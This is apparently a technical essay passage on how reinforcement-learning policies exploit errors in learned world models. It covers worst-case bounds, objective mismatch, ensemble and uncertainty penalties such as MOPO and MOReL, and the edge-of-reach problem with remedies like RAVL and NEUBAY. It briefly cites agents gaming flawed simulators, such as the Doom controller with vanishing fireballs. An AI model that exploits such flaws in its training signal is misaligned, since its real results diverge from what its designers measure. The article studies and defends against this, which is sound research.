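A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because a loss of 1 is about 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at 101. If the engineer instead tolerates misrankings worth up to 10% of the largest possible return, an error of 0.01 allows a horizon of about 12 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows about 1,100. The required accuracy then grows in proportion to the horizon rather than to its square, as it does in Jiang's way of counting.

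### A worst case that training may never reach

The theorem proves that an exploiting pair exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, as happened with the vanishing fireballs in Doom. In the example with gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3), a policy that follows the predicted gradient raises y three times as much as x. For every 0.01 added to x, the predicted return rises by 0.10 and the real return by 0.06, so training in the flawed model improves real performance at this point. It would start to reduce real performance only if the angle between the two gradients exceeded 90 degrees.

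Skalse and colleagues similarly concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts behaviour that scores badly by the proxy and well by the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find such behaviour.

A misranked pair of policies does not necessarily mean a large loss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its theoretical limits on misranking with actual misrankings in a three-state world with an effective horizon of 10, using policies defined by a single parameter. For a model with a worst-case error of 0.81, the limit was 8.79, but the largest actual misranking was 0.66. Another model had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger misranking, 4.35. A third, which mixed the true transition probabilities with 30% random transitions, had an error of 0.14 and misranked nothing. In these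 examples, the worst-case error was a poor guide to the damage, which depended on whether the errors favoured the wrong policies.

The guarantee also has the opposite weakness, because a single local error can make it nearly useless. Suppose the maze model is perfect except for one imaginary gap in a wall. When the agent moves into the wall there, the model predicts the wrong square with certainty, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is only 2 steps. The formula applies unchanged because the maze's rewards of −1 and 0 also span a range of 1. A guarantee for every policy must use the model's worst error, since some policy will go straight to that gap.

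For a single policy, Jiang's version of the lemma requires only the model's average error over the states and actions that the policy meets in the real environment. This average is high for the robot that heads for the imaginary gap, because it spends its real run pushing against the wall, and zero for a policy that stays in the corridors. But an engineer can't compute the average before training, because training determines where the policy goes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives another version of the lemma, whose two terms are the model's error on the recorded data and the divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Low error on the recorded data is therefore reassuring only if the new policy stays close to the old one.

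Measuring δ would also take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an action has no unpredicted outcome with a probability of 1% or more, the robot would have to try it about 300 times without a surprise. For a probability of 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 tries, repeated for every action in every state. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, which makes this possible in principle. But a real robot's joint angles vary continuously, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

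### Accurate predictions and bad plans

Engineers seldom measure worst-case error. They usually train a model to predict recorded transitions and choose the version with the lowest average error on held-out data. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues tested whether this selects models that are good for control. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned using it. The planner tended to earn more with more accurate models when accuracy was measured on expert runs, but there was no clear relation when it was measured on data covering the whole range of states. Reward also peaked far from the point in training where prediction error was lowest.

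They then took a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the held-out data improved slightly. The altered model led to nearly the same plans, except for a spike in the controls at one moment. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such models, but anyone choosing between the two models by the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse one.

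Lambert and colleagues call the problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained to predict accurately while the user wants high reward. As a partial remedy, they gave more weight to training examples near the best known route. The planner then learned the task from less data, but the method requires knowing a good route in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys other proposed solutions. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks for models that generate video-like predictions still emphasise visual quality and don't test whether an agent can act on the predictions.

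Recent studies have tried to identify which prediction errors matter, many of them in latent world models, which predict compressed states instead of images. A planner uses such a model to predict where each candidate sequence of actions will lead, then ranks the sequences by how close their predicted end states are to the compressed image of a goal. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the prediction error into a part that all candidates share and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs produced a better ranking than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

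Error shared across plans can matter too. If the goal is at 10 and two plans would actually end at 8 and 9, the second is better, but a model that adds 3 to both predictions puts them at 11 and 12 and makes the first look better. In a separate test where the agent carried out the selected actions, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks.

Planning can also succeed even when the model's scores are poor. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed candidate action sequences from planning with two published models. In a maze task, the agent reached its goal in 91% of runs, but the top-scoring sequence at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than one chosen at random. A wide search and frequent replanning from new observations helped compensate for the poor scores. An agent that commits to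 a long plan cannot correct its course this way.

In other cases the model holds the information the agent needs, but the planner uses it badly. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang examined planners that look a certain number of steps ahead, carry out only the first few and then plan again. These planners scored each plan by its predicted final state, even though the agent would always replan before reaching it. Scoring the state at the end of the steps actually carried out repaired performance on two standard tasks. On a harder navigation task with a distant door, no planner that scored plans with a single number succeeded in more than 26.5% of runs. A planner that chose intermediate waypoints and left the movements between them to a local controller succeeded in 78.8% to 92.7% of runs. A better measure of prediction error would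 not have revealed this fault in the planner.

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving agent whose compressed state was again usable but whose forecasts were not. A simple classifier could read task-relevant information from states based on real observations, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On imagined states, its score fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 steps, so the transition model was losing the information as it predicted further ahead. The agent avoided no obstacles without extra position data that a real vehicle would not have. Disagreement among the members of its ensemble detected obstacles with a score of only 0.52, close to chance.

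## How do ensembles and uncertainty penalties restrain the policy?

A learned model will be wrong somewhere, so most defences against exploitation are meant to reduce how much the policy gains from the model's errors. This requires an estimate of where the errors are, which usually comes from an ensemble of models. Suppose five models estimate the return from two actions, one common in the records and the other rare.

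| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.06 |
| Unfamiliar action | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

A policy trained in model 4 alone would choose the unfamiliar action and expect a return of 11. The mean over all five models is only 6, but that still beats the familiar action's 5. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean reverses the choice, because it leaves about 4.9 for the familiar action and 2.8 for the unfamiliar one. (Real methods usually compare the models' predictions of the next state rather than of the return.)

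### Averaging over models

PILCO, the 2011 method by Deisenroth and Rasmussen, averages over its model's uncertainty. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a variance for each predicted change of state. PILCO starts with a bell curve of possible states, passes it through the model, fits a new bell curve to the result, and repeats this to the end of the task. It then calculates the expected reward and how a small change in each controller parameter would alter that reward. It uses these calculations to improve the controller, runs the new controller on the real system, and refits the model with the new data. One controller learned to swing up and balance a pole on a cart from less than 20 seconds of real experience.

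Averaging the reward over possible outcomes can discourage risky plans without an explicit penalty, depending on the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for ending within a metre of a target and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is centred on the target, the expected reward is almost 1 when the standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but only 0.26 when it is 3 metres. If the forecast is centred 5 metres away, the same increase in standard deviation raises the expected reward from almost 0 to 0.07. PILCO therefore tends to try uncertain plans when every plan looks poor, and to avoid them once a reliable plan looks good.

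Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, replaces the Gaussian process with five neural networks. To score a sequence of actions, the program simulates it many times, assigns each run to one of the networks, and draws the next states from that network's predicted distributions. It averages the returns, generates new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then the program plans again. If a trick works in only one of the five models, it raises the average by only a fifth of its gain. But a large enough gain can still give a sequence the highest average, as model 4's estimate of 11 does in the table.

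### Checking updates and shortening rollouts

ME-TRPO, the 2018 method by Kurutach and colleagues, uses an ensemble to decide when to stop training. Each imagined step uses a model picked at random, which makes it harder for the policy to adapt to any one model's errors. After every few updates, the program runs the policy in each model and measures the share of models in which its return has risen. If that share falls below a threshold, 70% in the experiments, training stops and the policy collects new data from the real environment. Switching to the unfamiliar action would raise the return only in models 3 and 4, so the check would fail at 40% even though the mean return rises. ME-TRPO matched standard model-free methods on several simulated movement tasks with far less real data.

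MBPO, the 2019 method by Janner and colleagues, limits how far the policy can move away from real data. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, at most 5% is misplaced after five steps. The starting states come from all parts of the recorded runs, so short rollouts can still cover the later stages of a long task. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method after 3 million. But a short rollout needs an estimate of the return beyond its last step, and some researchers blame that estimate, more than model error, for failures in offline training.

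All four methods were designed for online training, where new data can correct errors the methods miss. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested MBPO offline on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded datasets. A random policy scores about 0 on D4RL and an expert about 100. One dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, combines expert runs with mediocre ones. MBPO scored 9.7 on this dataset, while a program that simply imitated the recorded actions scored 35.8.

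### Subtracting a penalty

MOPO trains a policy in much the same way as MBPO but lowers the predicted reward r̂ wherever the model seems unreliable:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u estimates the model's error and λ weights the penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO, since MOPO trains the model only once.

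The penalty is meant to make the policy's return in the model a lower bound on its real return. To see how, imagine that the policy runs in the model for its first few steps and in the real environment afterwards. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a predicted one. If V(s) is the policy's real return from state s, this changes the return, before discounting, by

G(s, a) = (mean of V(s′) under the model) − (mean of V(s′) in reality).

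Moving the switch from the start of the run to the end turns the real return J(π) into the predicted return Ĵ(π). The gap between them is therefore the sum of all the changes, averaged over imagined rollouts:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = average of (γG₀ + γ²G₁ + γ³G₂ + …).

If λu is at least γ|G| at every step, the penalties remove at least as much return as the model's errors added, so the penalised return cannot exceed the real return.

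G depends on the unknown function V, so Yu and colleagues bound G using only the model's error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and the effective horizon h, and |G| is at most h times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. The lower bound therefore holds if u is never smaller than that distance and λ = γh. At the imaginary gap in the maze wall, the distance is 1. With a horizon of 10 (γ = 0.9), the penalty there is 9, the most that a false prediction at that step could add to the return.

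This bound is more useful than the safe horizon, which a single bad square could shrink to 2 steps. A policy pays the penalty only at states it visits in imagination, so one that stays in the corridors pays nothing for the gap. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return satisfies, for every other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π),

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u over π's imagined rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty takes λε(π) off the score of π, and the model may already have underestimated its return by the same amount. If π is the policy that collected the data, the model should be fairly accurate wherever π goes, so ε(π) should be small. MOPO should then do at least about as well as the policy it learned from.

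All of this requires the error estimate u to be at least as large as the true error for every state and action. Yu and colleagues assume such an estimate in the proof, but their program uses the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts for the next state and reward. They acknowledge that this choice "lacks theoretical guarantees". The theory also assumes that the reward function is known, while the program learns it from data.

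The theoretical penalty can also be very severe. With a horizon of 100, λ is 99, so a 1% error brings a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward for a step. Yu and colleagues tune λ instead, so the theorem gives a reason to subtract an error estimate but doesn't guarantee the performance of the program they ran.

### An absorbing state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related method at about the same time. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. Known pairs keep the model's predictions, while unknown pairs lead to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. If κ is 1 in the maze, entering HALT is as bad as wandering forever.

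In theory, a pair is known only if the total variation distance there is guaranteed to be at most a small number α. If rewards lie between −R and R and κ = R, the return in this pessimistic model exceeds the real return by at most

2γRα/(1−γ)²,

plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. With R = 1, α = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, this is 1.8, on a scale from −10 to 10.

Pessimism can also rule out the best policy. Kidambi and colleagues show that if the best policy would enter unknown territory after T steps, this adds at most 2Rγᵀ/(1−γ) to the loss. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, where returns range from −100 to 100, the bound is about 181 for T = 10 and 1.3 for T = 500. They also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better, because the records contain no information about places the best policy needs to visit.

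The practical version trains four models and labels a state-action pair unknown when the largest difference between any two predictions exceeds a threshold. In the five-model example, the largest difference in estimated return is 0.2 for the familiar action and 9 for the unfamiliar one. Any threshold between those values would send the unfamiliar action to HALT.

Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over such a cut-off because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. A robot using MOPO could cross two poorly recorded squares if the route beyond them were good enough, while one using MOReL would halt at the first.

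Later methods differ in what happens at the boundary. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the absorbing state but gives it a reward of 0. This deters the policy only if it would otherwise earn positive rewards. In the maze, where each step has a reward of -1, the absorbing state would be as attractive as the exit. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) use disagreement to end an imagined rollout and apply no penalty.

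### What the penalties changed

MOPO scored higher than unpenalised MBPO on 11 of 12 D4RL datasets. On the twelfth, which contains expert and mediocre runs by a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0. Simple imitation scored 111.9, so MOPO fell far short of the behaviour in the dataset. Either MOPO underestimated its model's error somewhere, or the theorem's limit on how much it could lose was high.

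Yu and colleagues also compared penalties on four tasks. The first two in the table use D4RL datasets. In the other two, the recorded data come from a robot running straight ahead, but the new policy must make HalfCheetah jump or a four-legged robot called Ant run at a 30-degree angle. The figures are average returns with standard deviations.

| Task | No penalty | Predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | Ensemble disagreement | True model error |
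|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, running | 6409 ± 429 | 6406 ± 35 | 6449 ± 115 | 6984 ± 148 |
| Walker2d, walking | 1421 ± 359 | 1916 ± 611 | 1924 ± 752 | not available |
| HalfCheetah, jumping | −981 ± 5625 | 4017 ± 144 | 3577 ± 461 | 3819 ± 136 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 19 ± 49 | 2531 ± 137 | 2256 ± 288 | not available |

The penalty hardly mattered when HalfCheetah only had to run, but it was essential when the policy had to go beyond the recorded behaviour. MOPO's jumping policy earned more than twice the return of the best recorded run. But when Ant had to run at 60 degrees, MOPO's average return was 841, compared with 1,954 for the best recorded run. At 90 degrees, MOPO's average return was negative.

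The last column comes from a test that uses the simulator to measure the model's true error, which a real offline user couldn't do. Using the true error raised the return by about 9% on one task and lowered it by 5% on the other. Yu and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that their error estimate works well.

MOReL averaged 64.4 on the same 12 types of D4RL dataset, compared with 36.6 for MOPO. The methods also train their policies with different algorithms, so this gap doesn't show that MOReL's cut-off is better than MOPO's gradual penalty. Kidambi and colleagues isolated the effect of pessimism better by comparing MOReL with and without it. Without pessimism, the policy often did as well as earlier offline methods, but its real return on three of four robots could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With pessimism, the real return rose steadily and the predicted return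 never went far above it.

### When all the models are wrong together

Suppose all five models estimate the unfamiliar action's return at 6 when the true return is 1. The standard deviation of their estimates is 0, so the penalty is 0 for any λ. MOReL treats the action as known, and ME-TRPO's check passes in all five models. The policy takes the action and receives 1, giving up a real return of 5.

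*Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) applies a disagreement penalty to a bargaining game and states as an assumption that models tend to differ where data are scarce.

Unrepresentative data are one likely source of shared errors. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn mainly from one environment but act in another, where gravity or friction, for example, is different. Its datasets hold 200 times as many transitions from the first environment as from the second. A model trained on the mixture mostly learns the first environment's physics, and in the paper's tests MOPO scored much lower than a method that learned the differences between the two environments. Every member of an ensemble trained on this mixture would be biased in the same direction, so adding members would not help.

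The penalty can miss errors even when they are independent across models, because training selects for errors in the penalty as well as in the reward. Suppose a familiar action and an unfamiliar one both have a true return of 5. The familiar action's return is known, but five models estimate the unfamiliar one's with independent, normally distributed errors. After subtracting one standard deviation, the unfamiliar action still looks better about 6% of the time, when the five estimates are all fairly high and close together. Among 100 such actions, at least one will almost certainly look better than the familiar one. Doubling the penalty (λ = 2) reduces the rate to 0.8%, but the chance of at least one in 100 looking better is still about 55%.

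Another problem with MOPO's estimate is that the standard deviation a network predicts is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself. On a slippery floor that the robot has crossed thousands of times, the model may predict the odds of slipping exactly, but MOPO would still penalise the randomness. In a room with no data, it might apply almost no penalty. The robots in the D4RL comparison move in a deterministic simulator, where there is little real randomness for MOPO to penalise by mistake, so its results there may not carry over to noisier environments.

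Ensemble disagreement, which MOReL penalizes and some curiosity methods reward, is less prone to these faults. But *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that no single uncertainty measure works best in every environment.

### How well do the estimates track real errors?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six uncertainty estimates with the models' true errors. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on datasets that other policies had collected. In the other, they trained policies in the models without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed each imagined step of those policies in the simulator to see what would really have happened.

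The table gives rank correlations for four of the estimates. A value of 1 means the estimate ranks the errors in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
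| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| One member's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines the spread between members with the variance each one predicts, scored best or tied for best in every column. MOPO's and MOReL's estimates did nearly as well, so the difference between their D4RL scores probably has other causes. All three estimates became less reliable for HalfCheetah on the policies that exploited the model, where a penalty is most needed, but they stayed reliable for Hopper.

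Lu and colleagues trained their exploiting policies without a penalty, so those policies had no incentive to seek out states where the uncertainty estimate was too low. A policy trained with the penalty does have that incentive, so the correlations could be worse for it.

A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee the lower bound. An estimate that is always a tenth of the true error would have a rank correlation of 1, and a λ ten times as large would correct it. But if the estimate is 0 at one square where the model is badly wrong, no λ can correct it there, and the correlation would hardly change.

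Conformal prediction puts a model's error estimates on a reliable scale. The user sets aside some of the data, measures the model's errors on it, and finds a threshold that covers, say, 90% of them. Errors on new data from the same source will then fall within the threshold at least 90% of the time on average, whatever their distribution. This guarantee no longer applies when a policy moves away from the recorded data, because the new data then come from a different source.

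*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies the idea to an ensemble of value estimates rather than to a world model. It divides the ensemble's disagreement in each state by one threshold calculated from held-out records. This makes the scale comparable between tasks but leaves the ranking of states by disagreement unchanged. If all the members make the same error, their disagreement is 0 before and after the division. Upadhyay describes the result as a global rescaling, with no guarantee for individual states.

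In a test with one training run per setting, removing the rescaling lowered the score on a Hopper dataset from 59.3 to 16.1. The full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results, apparently because those are best scores, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

### Choosing the weight of the penalty

In the five-model example, the policy switches to the familiar action once λ exceeds about 0.32. Switching avoids a loss of 3 if the unfamiliar action's true return is 2, but gives up a gain of 3 if it is 8. The five estimates are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use them to determine which λ is right.

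Ni and colleagues show the drawback of a large λ using a choice between two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the records contain no plays of the other. Their ensemble's predictions differed about ten times as much for the unknown machine as for the known one. With a large enough penalty, the agent always played the known machine, even when the unknown one paid out more often.

Yu and colleagues chose λ by testing policies in the environment. For most of the D4RL datasets, they tried values of 1 and 5 with rollouts of 1 and 5 steps, and reported the combination with the best final score. Their final settings had λ between 0.5 and 5. A hospital or carmaker that trains offline to avoid risky trials could not choose λ this way. Lu and colleagues improved on an earlier method by 43% using the same hyperparameter value in every environment, which suggests that tuning for each task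 isn't always necessary. They also found that longer rollouts usually helped when paired with larger penalties, so a λ that suits one rollout length may not suit another.

Upadhyay's results show how much the weight of an uncertainty penalty can matter. UNIQ includes a separate penalty that multiplies the ensemble's disagreement by a weight and subtracts the result from its value estimates. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a Walker2d dataset and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a Hopper dataset. Upadhyay chose the weight for each task using held-out records, which requires no real trials, but those records come from the old policy and so contain little evidence about the states that only the new policy would visit.

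## Is model error the real cause of failure, and is caution the right response?

If errors in the world model cause offline training to fail, a better model should help and a perfect one should solve the problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. Penalty-based methods did worse on most datasets than they had with the learned model, and they failed completely on several.

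### A perfect model and a worse policy

Sims and colleagues did not change the rest of the procedure. As in MOPO, each imagined rollout started from a recorded state and lasted only one or five steps. A perfect model has no errors to penalise, so every uncertainty penalty becomes zero, and methods that differ only in their penalties become identical.

The table gives average D4RL scores over six runs. MOBILE, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, uses a penalty based on disagreement between models. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' proposed remedy. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "mixed" data come from its training episodes.

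| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
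| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average over the nine datasets falls from 96.7 to 38.5. Two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly change, while all three Walker2d scores drop below 8. In a separate test on the last dataset, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights up to 200.

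### States at the edge of reach

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts. After each imagined step, the program updates Q(s, a) much as Dyna does, but using the action that the policy would choose in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The right-hand side, called the target, uses the estimated value of s′. That estimate normally improves too, because some rollouts continue from s′ and update it.

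Suppose the records cover squares 1 to 10 of a long corridor in the maze, and each rollout lasts five steps. The policy can reach square 15 only by starting at square 10 and moving right five times. The rollout then ends, so the policy never tries an action from square 15. Square 15 is an edge-of-reach state, which means that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but none can reach it sooner. Training uses its value in targets but never updates that value directly.

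If the value of square 15 starts at 0, the program treats the square as an exit. With γ = 0.9, moving right then looks worth −1 from square 14, −1.9 from square 13, and about −4.1 from square 10. If the real exit is nine moves to the left of square 10, the route to it is worth about −6.1, so the policy moves right. Generating more rollouts doesn't help, because they all stop at or before square 15.

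The value of an edge-of-reach state could start too low as easily as too high, but training favours overestimates, as it does with a model's errors. When a neural network estimates the values, an overestimate can also grow without limit. Suppose rewards are positive and the network always values the edge state 20% above the state before it. At γ = 0.99, each update then sets the earlier state's value to the reward plus 1.19 times its old value, and the edge state's value rises with it. After a hundred updates, the original error is about 30 million times larger.

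BorderWorld had a similar fault, but its border squares were states the agent could never enter. The agent can enter square 15, and the model may predict everything about it correctly. The problem is closer to one in model-free offline methods, whose updates rely on the values of actions missing from the records. A world model was supposed to solve that problem by letting the policy try those actions in imagined rollouts, but the policy can't try them in states where every rollout ends.

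### Rewards too small to explain the values

Sims and colleagues also looked for the same fault in training with an ordinary learned model. Without a penalty, the value estimates on a Walker2d dataset rose past 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, so values that large would require imagined rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The imagined rewards stayed below 10, so the return could not exceed 1,000. They averaged 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. On a HalfCheetah dataset they averaged 4.89, slightly below the true 5.01.

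A simpler experiment tested this explanation. An agent moved around a plane by adding its action to its position, and training used these exact dynamics. The full task lasted 30 steps, but the rollouts stopped after 10. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move toward places it had no experience of, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward. Training succeeded when Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, which changed the values of only 0.4% of the states sampled.

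### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains several value networks instead of penalising model error. It uses 10 networks on all but one dataset, where it uses 30, and builds each target from the lowest estimate:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)), with the minimum over all the networks i.

In states where the policy has tried actions, the networks have trained on similar data and mostly give similar values, so taking the minimum of those values changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, the networks' values are largely guesses. If ten guesses vary independently around some average, the lowest is typically about 1.5 standard deviations below it. The networks could still agree on a value that is too high, so RAVL adds a training term that encourages them to differ.

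RAVL keeps working with the true dynamics, averaging 96.0 over the nine datasets in the table. With learned models, it averages 77.3 across 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, so it is no better than the best penalty in that setting. RAVL is also still a form of caution, but Sims and colleagues argue that the caution should apply to the values of states where the policy has never acted rather than to the model's predictions.

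"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that earlier penalties worked by accident. Models tend to disagree more in states far from the recorded data. Edge-of-reach states also tend to be far from the data, so a penalty for disagreement would discourage the policy from visiting them. In three tests, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with the variance of RAVL's value estimates. These moderate correlations show that the two signals overlap, but not which problem the penalty solved.

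### How far the objection goes

MOPO's advantage over unpenalised MBPO on D4RL now looks like weak evidence that penalties prevent model exploitation. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models of the D4RL robots are already very accurate over a few steps, which leaves little error to exploit. They don't claim that this holds everywhere, and when they tested RAVL on an image-only version of the benchmark, they also kept an uncertainty penalty because it improved results.

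Edge-of-reach states cannot explain the vanishing fireballs in Doom either. That controller was trained on whole simulated games and scored on how long it survived. Its training used no value estimates that untrained states could corrupt.

The experiment with true dynamics is also artificial, because someone with a perfect model would have no reason to stop a rollout after five steps. Running each rollout to the end of the task would remove the edge. Choosing a rollout length is harder with a learned model, because short rollouts rely on value estimates that training may never have corrected, while long ones let the model's errors compound.

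### Averaging over possible worlds

Ni and colleagues choose long rollouts and drop the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each model in an ensemble as a world the agent might be in and trains a policy for the best average return:

- **Strict caution:** maximise the lowest return that the policy would earn in any plausible model.
- **NEUBAY:** maximise the average return over the models.

(MOPO's penalty is a softer version of the first.) The policy also has a memory of its past observations and actions, so it can infer which world it is in and adapt its behaviour.

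In the five-model example, a policy without memory that maximises the average return would always take the unfamiliar action, for an average of 6. If a policy with memory could find out which model was right without losing any return, it would take the unfamiliar action only in models 3 and 4, where that was better, and would average about 6.8. Real trials lose some return, so the benefit is smaller.

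Their two slot machines show the same advantage. Over 100 plays, the heavily penalised agent collects about 50 payouts from the known machine. A second agent that tries the unknown machine ten times and then settles on the better of the two would collect about 47 if the unknown machine pays out 20% of the time, and about 80 if it pays out 80% of the time. Ni and colleagues' trained agents showed this pattern, with slightly lower returns than the cautious agent when the unknown machine was worse and much higher returns when it was better.

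Those ten trials take place in the real world, after offline training has finished. They do little harm with slot machines, but a hospital might not accept ten trials of an unknown treatment even if the average outcome over many patients would be better.

### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs some other way to control inflated values. Over a rollout of H steps, the estimated return from the first state is

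r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂ᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴQ,

where Q is the estimated value of the last state. An error in Q is therefore multiplied by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for a five-step rollout, 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512 steps. A long rollout may still end at a state whose value is a guess, but the guess then has little influence on the states near the start.

NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement, but as a stopping rule. It ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest value measured on any recorded state and action. In 21 of 23 tasks lasting up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, compared with only a few steps for MBPO and MOPO.

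Stricter stopping rules did worse. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 99th percentile of the recorded disagreements, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 45.1. At the 90th percentile, it fell to 22.5. A tenth of the recorded steps exceed that threshold, so even a rollout that stayed close to the recorded data would last about ten steps on average. Scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets, and the value estimates were far too high, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

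Long rollouts also need a stable model. NEUBAY limits how far a predicted state can move in one step by using layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales a network's internal signals. In a HalfCheetah test without it, the predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps. NEUBAY also uses 100 models, and with only 5 its average D4RL score fell to 65.9. Each rollout uses one model throughout, whereas ME-TRPO switches models at every step. If the model kept changing, the policy could not use its memory to identify the world it was in.

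### Where penalties still win

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets, covering simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and an ant-like robot in a maze. NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of them, and three of those gains were statistically significant. But its average in every group of tasks was below that of the best competing method. On the 12 D4RL datasets with walking robots, it scored 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best method. In the ant mazes, it scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method.

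The results depended on the data. "Coverage" here means how much of the range of possible states and actions the records contain.

| Type of data | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

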